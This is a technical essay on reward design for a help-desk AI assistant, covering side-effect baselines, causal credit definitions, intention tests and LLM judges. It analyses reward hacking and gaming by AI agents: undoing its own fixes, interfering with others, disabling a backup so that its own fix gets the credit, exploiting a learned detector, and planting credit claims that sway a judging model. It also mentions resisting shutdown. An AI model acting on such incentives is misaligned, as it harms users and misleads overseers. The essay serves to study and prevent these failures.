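Most of these repairs compare the assistant with one that does nothing, and other baselines are possible. Their faults are best known from research on side effects, where a designer worries about damage that the task reward leaves out, such as deleted files on a help desk that measures only satisfaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

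reward = r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s the actual state of the world, s′ the baseline state, d a measure of how far apart the two states are, and β the weight of the penalty.

If s′ is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, although this brings it no closer to its own goal. They call this interference. On the help desk, an assistant with this baseline has a reason to block a colleague's update to the user's settings.

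If s′ is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing since the start, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, and the agent does not interfere. But suppose the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. An assistant would be offsetting if it fixed a problem, waited for the user to report that she was satisfied, and then uninstalled the fix.

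Offsetting happens because the penalty counts every difference from the baseline as damage. If it used a signed difference that included the vase, the agent would gain from the vase's survival and lose that gain by putting the vase back on the belt.

A stepwise baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead. The agent is penalized for each effect only once, so it has no reason to undo its work. But delayed effects can go unpenalized. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. The evaluator therefore has to project both situations forward with the agent inactive, which is known as an inaction rollout.

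Even with rollouts, the stepwise penalty can discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. They recommend running the baseline from the start instead, but this brings back the problem of the vase on the belt unless the task reward covers everything the task was meant to achieve.

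Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline both lets the agent close the door and stops it from putting the vase back. Rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains completed would prevent harmful offsetting, but it would also give the agent a reason to resist being shut down. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing a temporary change soon afterwards is often welcome, but reversing a long-standing one can do serious harm because people have come to rely on it.

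Whether the signed difference discourages the assistant from disabling the backup also depends on the baseline. Suppose the assistant handles 100 tickets and can disable the backup just before the first one.

| Starting point of the "doing nothing" comparison | Backup on | Backup off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first ticket | 18 | 10 |
| Afresh at each ticket | 18 | 89.2 |
| Afresh at each action, with rollouts over 10 tickets | 18 | 82 |
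| Afresh at each action, with rollouts over all 100 | 18 | 10 |

When the comparison restarts at each ticket, the assistant scores 0.10 on the first. On each of the other 99, the backup is already off in the baseline, so the assistant scores 0.90. Rollouts correct this by subtracting 0.80 for every ticket on which an inactive assistant would have left the user without help. If they cover all 100 tickets, they subtract 80 from the 90 that the fixes add, which gives the correct total of 10, but rollouts over 10 tickets subtract only 8.

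Recent work hasn't produced a baseline without faults. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) again uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction. The paper's method penalises harmful effects but doesn't reward helpful ones, so an agent that closes the door can't recover its earlier penalty, as it could under a signed score.

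Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a more demanding comparison for robots that jointly cause damage, for example by blocking a corridor with large shelves. They compare the damage with the least that each robot could have brought about by acting differently, then rescale the results so that the shares add up to the total. If the damage is as bad as it can be, and one of two robots could have prevented all of it while the other could have prevented none, the first gets about 2/3 of the blame and the second still gets about 1/3.

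Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy, and point out that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause an outcome that would have occurred anyway. For measuring an assistant's contribution, the default seems the better choice, but "doing nothing" still needs a definition. It could mean that the assistant sits idle, in which case 80% of users are satisfied and the assistant's contribution is 0.18. It could also mean that the company never bought the assistant, in which case a second backup might have brought satisfaction to 95%, and the contribution would be 0.03. Disabling the existing backup lowers either figure by 0.08, so the choice of definition affects what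 the company pays more than it affects what the assistant does.

Whoever benefits from the score shouldn't choose the alternative it is measured against afterwards. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price the risks of agents' actions, specifies the "no action" alternative in a contract. The operator then can't wait to see the charge and pick whichever alternative makes it smallest.

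### What the causal wording was for

The designer wrote "cause" to avoid giving reward for luck or other people's work. The signed difference does that on average without identifying whose fix worked, so the remaining question is when anyone needs to know whose it was.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that causal judgements help people find the right thing to change. This explains why an investigator blames a fire on a short circuit instead of the oxygen in the room, but not why people distinguish Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle, from Billy, whose rock came too late. Anyone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both throws, whichever rock would arrive first.

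Hitchcock replies that knowing the active route helps to find the right combination of interventions, since stopping Suzy saves the bottle if one also stops Billy. But that combination is the same whichever rock arrives first. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't help either. Under that definition, stopping Suzy saves the bottle if we hold fixed only the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. But once Suzy is stopped, holding that fact fixed means blocking Billy's rock or taking the bottle away, which is as much work as stopping Billy. Causal tests do help with some interventions. In the gun-loading example, one can save the prisoner without stopping the person who loads the gun that is never fired.

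Suzy and Billy differ more clearly when the question is who is responsible. "Billy would have broken it anyway" is a poor excuse for Suzy. But how much the difference matters still depends on why we hold people responsible. The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that punishment and reward are ways of shaping future behaviour. If so, Billy needs as much discouragement as Suzy. Michael Moore thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong they actually do. On his view, a would-be killer whose bullet arrives too late deserves less punishment than the one who killed the victim, and can reasonably feel relieved.

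A training reward is an instrument of Schlick's kind, since its purpose is to change what the agent does next. It should therefore depend on the assistant's expected contribution, and which of two working fixes arrived first should matter only if the user benefits from speed. The company may also review events afterwards to decide who earned a fee, explain to a user why her settings changed, or find out which agent needs correcting. Causal tests are better suited to these reviews than to optimisation, because the reviews depend on what actually happened.

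This separation fails if the company uses the reviews to decide which assistants to keep. In the race between two fixes, a company that keeps whichever assistant gets credit for the most tickets will prefer one that disables its backup and scores 0.90 to one that scores 0.54. It would then be selecting for sabotage even if no assistant had ever been trained on the reviews.

### The case for keeping the causal wording

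Prohibitions give the best reason to keep a causal condition in the objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, which the paper takes from Beckers and colleagues, a decision harms her if it causes the harm. Suppose an assistant can gain 0.1 of a point by deleting a user's only copy of a file, which another agent would otherwise delete with probability 0.95. If losing the file subtracts a full point, the expected signed difference is only −0.05, which is smaller than the gain, so the assistant deletes the file. A rule that subtracts a point for causing the loss would deter it.

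The rule needs a definition of "cause" that still applies when someone else would have brought about the same outcome. Under the but-for test, the assistant could evade the rule by making sure that somebody else was ready to delete the file. The modified definition counts the assistant as a cause if it deletes the file first. The rule should also cover parts of causes, in case both deletions take effect together.

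The causal wording also gives an agent more reason to improve when its backup is good. If the assistant raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, its signed score rises by only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, while its score under the original Halpern–Pearl definition with simultaneous fixes rises by 0.40. A company that expects to lose the backup one day might want the stronger incentive. It could get the same effect by switching the backup off for some training tickets, as long as the assistant cannot influence which ones.

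Finally, the signed difference on a single ticket depends on whether the backup would have solved the problem, which nobody observed. Whose fix took effect can be checked in a log, so two parties arguing over a $0.99 fee may reasonably prefer a rule based on that, even though it would be a bad rule to optimise.

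## Checking an objective before use

Before training an agent on an objective, a designer can apply it to a few small cases where she already knows what she wants to reward. She should write down her own answers before calculating anything, because a verdict is easy to accept once a formula has produced it.

### A test suite of known cases

The table scores eight kinds of conduct from earlier sections. The second column gives one designer's answers. The signed difference compares the agent's whole conduct with doing nothing, while the other tests apply only to the named action.

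| Case and conduct | Intended | But-for | Modified definition, causes only | Productive causation | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: the fix that worked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption: the backup's late fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overdetermination: one of two simultaneous fixes | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Double prevention: cancelling a scheduled rollback | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
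| Omission: not interrupting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch: routing between two good teams | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpoisoned coffee: cancelling a rollback nobody scheduled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arranged rescue: cancelling a rollback the agent scheduled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three causal tests disagrees with her answers in four rows, so counting the mistakes doesn't help her choose between them. For each test, she should instead ask how easily an agent can bring about the cases where it leads to overpayment. An agent can stay silent, reroute tickets or arrange rescues as often as it likes, so an overpayment in those rows could recur on every ticket.

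When an objective gives the agent too little reward, the person checking it should ask what the agent could remove to get the reward. Under the but-for test, the agent in the preemption row could remove the backup. The signed difference also gives too little reward there, but this is less dangerous because it doesn't reward disabling the backup.

She can generate further cases mechanically from the minimal sets of basic events that are enough for the outcome. Caltais and colleagues prove that, in a model built only from "and" and "or", if the events in one such set happen and no other basic events do, each of them is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. In the model of the unused draft, S = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, one such set is the draft and its approval, and the other is the alternative solution alone.

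These cases have known answers, so she can use them to find errors in the software that applies a definition. The three definitions agree on all of these cases, so to choose between the definitions she needs cases with a surplus event, such as a draft that nobody approved on a ticket that somebody else solved.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The suite shows what an objective rewards, but an agent trained on that objective may learn to pursue something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in a way that an observer can test by changing the agent's surroundings. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

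In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, but he would still have one if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will lead to both.

Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative policy and U the agent's utility. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

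expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂, with Y held at the values it would have had under π,

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. The full definition also lets the guarantee apply only in certain circumstances, so that lucky successes don't count as intended.

To apply this to the help desk, suppose that the assistant has no backup, its fix works with probability 0.9, and sending a fix lowers its score by 0.05 points. Its expected score is then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 if it sends a fix and 0 if it waits, under either an outcome objective or a causal one. Now suppose that an engineer promises to solve every ticket still open at the end of the day, and that the objective does not depend on speed.

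An assistant whose objective is the user's satisfaction now gets 1 for waiting and 0.95 for sending a fix, so it waits. An assistant whose objective is to cause that satisfaction, under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, still gets 0.85 for sending a fix, because a working fix counts as a cause even if the engineer would otherwise have stepped in. It gets 0 for waiting, so it keeps sending fixes the user doesn't need.

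An assistant that seeks but-for credit also waits. Because of the engineer's promise, the assistant's fix can no longer make a difference, so it would lose 0.05 and earn nothing by acting. To distinguish this assistant from one that seeks satisfaction, the designer can add a simulated switch that cancels the promise. The assistant that seeks satisfaction leaves the switch alone, because cancelling the promise would reduce its score from 1 to 0.85. The one that seeks but-for credit cancels the promise and raises its score from 0 to 0.85.

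An assistant might also keep sending fixes out of habit. The designer can check for this by removing the engineer and instead guaranteeing the assistant its point for causing satisfaction, whatever it does.

| Why the assistant sends fixes | Satisfaction guaranteed | Given a switch for that guarantee | Only credit guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy the user | Waits | Leaves it on | Sends |
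| To be a but-for cause | Waits | Turns it off, then sends | Waits |
| To be a cause under the modified definition | Sends | Gains nothing by using it | Waits |
| Habit | Sends | Ignores it | Sends |

A theorem in *The Reasons that Agents Act* supports the reasoning behind the first column. According to the theorem, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof shows that the decision passes the but-for test in that model without holding any other variables fixed. So an assistant that believes the user will be satisfied whatever it does must be sending fixes for some reason other than to satisfy her.

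The theorem is about what the assistant believes, so an assistant that doubts the engineer's promise may have good reason to continue. Before drawing any conclusion, the designer should let the assistant see the engineer keep the promise on many tickets.

An agent can also act for several reasons at once. The paper describes a donor who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her one of these benefits doesn't change what she does, even though she intends all three. Similarly, an assistant that keeps working after the engineer's promise may care about the user as well as credit.

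### What the test found in trained agents

*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was nearby, which suggests that it did intend to get the coin.

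The first agent had always been rewarded for getting the coin, and its behaviour in training gave no sign that it was pursuing anything else. A help desk assistant could have the same problem. If every training ticket needs a fix, the assistant earns the same reward whether it aims to have users satisfied, to be the cause of their satisfaction, or just to send fixes. A designer who wants the assistant to learn the difference has to include tickets on which these aims earn different rewards.

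The paper also applies the test to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. In another conversation, it was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once he had said the word, but continued if he said "apple" instead.

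One result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it refused once his knowledge was guaranteed. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about.

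These are single conversations with an old model, so they show how to run the test but not how reliable it is. They suggest two precautions for the help desk. The designer should guarantee satisfaction by changing what happens to tickets, not by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions. She should also guarantee something irrelevant, as the paper did with "apple", to see whether any change of the same size alters the assistant's behaviour.

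### Whether anyone can compute the score

A program can check the test suite by trying every possibility, because each case has only a few variables. Live tickets may need much larger models, and checking a single event under the modified definition is already NP-complete. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) cites results for candidates that may contain several events. These place the problem in the class D₁ᴾ under the modified definition and, in general, in a harder class, Σ₂ᴾ, under the original definition.

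An objective that divides credit needs the complete list of causes, and Woydt and colleagues give an algorithm that provably finds all of them under the modified definition. It assumes the outcome did not occur and works backward through the equations to find every combination of values compatible with that. It then splits each set of variables it might intervene on into variables to change and variables to freeze. If one of the compatible combinations matches both the actual context and the frozen values, the changed variables are a candidate cause. Finally, it discards any candidate that contains a smaller one.

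Each variable upstream of the outcome can be changed, frozen or left alone, so a model can need up to 3ᵃ checks, where a is the number of upstream variables. The preemption model has four such variables and needs at most 81 checks. A model with 14 could need about 4.8 million.

Woydt and colleagues tested the algorithm on random models of yes-or-no variables, using a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. It finished on all 390 models with 3 to 15 variables but ran out of memory on models with 16. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory would allow only about one more variable. Other programs are faster, but they look for a single cause, and some can miss causes that exist.

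Checking is much easier for some models, such as fault trees, where the classification of causes by Caltais and colleagues leads to a quick test under the modified definition. A candidate made up of k basic events that all happened passes if removing all k prevents the outcome and restoring any single one brings it back. This takes k + 1 evaluations of the tree. However, the paper's introduction lists the modified definition as NP-complete for fault trees and the updated one as polynomial, which is hard to reconcile with this result if the task is to check a given candidate.

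The original definition is also easy to apply to most of the fault trees that engineers use. An event is usually a cause if a chain of events that all happened connects it to the outcome. Exceptions can arise only on paths where an "and" and an "or" share an input, and Caltais and colleagues found such paths in only 10 of 54 real fault trees. A designer who can describe her help desk without "not" could use these shortcuts, but the preemption model needs a "not" to show that the backup's fix came too late.

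### Replacing the search with an average

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that doesn't need to search for a witness. The program repeatedly picks some candidate causes to vary and some other variables to freeze at their actual values. For each selection, it runs the model once with the candidates' actual values and once with alternatives. It then calculates how often the outcome holds in the first run and fails in the second.

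The main example is a bank that normally checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and probably still refused. But if the evaluator freezes the fact that she didn't fail a credit check, being a man would have got her the loan. In a version with some chance events, freezing gives her gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without freezing, the scores are 0.210 and 0.240, which is the wrong order.

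Urbaniak and colleagues report that their scores agreed with the exact theory in all ten checks on standard types of case. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a variable's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. With an hour's computing time, their method handled larger problems than exact enumeration could. They acknowledge that it needs no less computation in the worst case, because random sampling may take as long as a full search to find a rare witness.

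An average can also change when the list of variables does. In the preemption case, suppose the assistant's fix is the only candidate and the program freezes BF half the time. Removing the fix leaves the user dissatisfied only when BF is frozen, so the assistant scores 1/2. If AF can also be frozen, independently and half the time, removing the fix has an effect only when BF is frozen and AF isn't, so the score falls to 1/4. Someone could therefore halve the assistant's reward by adding AF to the list, although a search for a witness would give the same result with either list.

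A sensible compromise is to use an exact algorithm on the test suite and an approximate one on live tickets. The designer can then check whether the two agree on the suite and on a sample of the simpler live tickets.

### Detectors that learn what the agent caused

All of these methods need equations, but nobody can write them all down in robotics, so researchers there have trained detectors to recognise when one object affects another. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) begins with a robot that pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 on a line. An obstacle stands far behind the block, at position 20. Existing definitions count the obstacle's position as a cause of the successful push, because the obstacle could have been in front of the block.

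One way to check whether a variable is a cause is to learn regions of the state space in which the outcome doesn't depend on it. If an obstacle is well away from a block's path, moving the obstacle makes no difference to the outcome, so its position is not a cause. An assistant that stays out of a user's way resembles the distant obstacle, so this approach might avoid rewarding its silence. A detector built this way reportedly identified causes much more accurately than earlier rules of thumb, such as assuming that nearby objects interact.

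However, the detector learns the regions from recorded data, so an agent that produces the data can influence them. As with norms based on frequency, an assistant might change what counts as a cause by behaving differently on many tickets.

*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, which applies a but-for condition to one moment at a time. One object counts as affecting another if the second object's next state would have had a different probability without the first. A trained model predicts the second object's next state with and without the first object, and the detector reports an interaction if the difference is above a threshold.

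Checking whether an agent's actions affected an outcome can help select training data. A common technique treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching whatever state it reached. If a robot is learning to push a block, this rewards attempts in which it never touched the block, since the block "reached" where it already was. Keeping only attempts in which the robot's actions affected the block let it learn from as little as a quarter of the data.

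If a designer used this detector to assign rewards on the help desk, it would probably give the following verdicts:

- In the preemption case, the assistant gets credit, because at the moment its fix takes effect, the backup's hasn't arrived.
- An assistant that does nothing gets no credit, because removing it changes nothing.
- Cancelling a rollback earns no credit unless the designer adds a further rule, because it affects only the rollback.
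- Two fixes that take effect at the same moment may both go unrewarded, as they do under the but-for test.

The detector is therefore closer to production than to dependence. But it has the same weakness as the cleaning robot's reward. A robot that pushes a block away and then pushes it back affects the block both times, so a reward for interactions would encourage the robot to keep pushing. This matters less when the detector only selects training data, because the robot still has to reach its goal to earn a reward.

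The detector also makes mistakes that an agent could exploit. Chuck and colleagues point out that removing an object can put the prediction model in a situation unlike any in its training data. The model may then assign a low probability to the actual outcome, which looks like evidence that the object mattered. They reduce the problem by retraining the model on its own estimates of which objects interact. But they weren't training an agent to maximise the detector's output. Such an agent would have a reason to seek out unusual situations where the model predicts badly, so the designer should test the detector in those situations as well as typical ones.

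### Using a language model as the judge

A help desk's records are mostly text, so a designer may ask a language model to read each ticket and decide who caused the user's satisfaction. The model's decisions then serve as the definition of "cause" that the assistant learns from, so the designer should run the model on the same test suite, with each case written as a realistic ticket.

She should present each case in several versions that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter to her. People's causal judgements shift with the order of events and with whether someone broke a rule, and a model that learned from human writing may do the same. In one pair of tickets, the assistant could cancel the rollback a day before it was due in the first and a minute before in the second. In another pair, company policy could permit the backup to step in in one ticket and forbid it in the other. If the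 assistant's credit differs within a pair, an agent trained on these verdicts may learn to act at the last minute, or to prefer colleagues who break the rules.

The assistant's messages need a separate check, because the judge reads them. The designer can take a ticket that the backup solved, add a message in which the assistant claims credit, and see whether the verdict changes. GPT-4's response to one added sentence about an explosive suggests how much a small change in wording can matter.

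She can limit these risks by asking the language model whether the assistant's fix installed correctly and whether the problem was still there when the backup's fix arrived, rather than who caused the user's satisfaction. A program can then put the answers into the equations and apply the definition she chose. The model can still get a fact wrong, but she can check its answers against the system's logs. She couldn't check an answer about the cause this way, because no log records which event was the cause.
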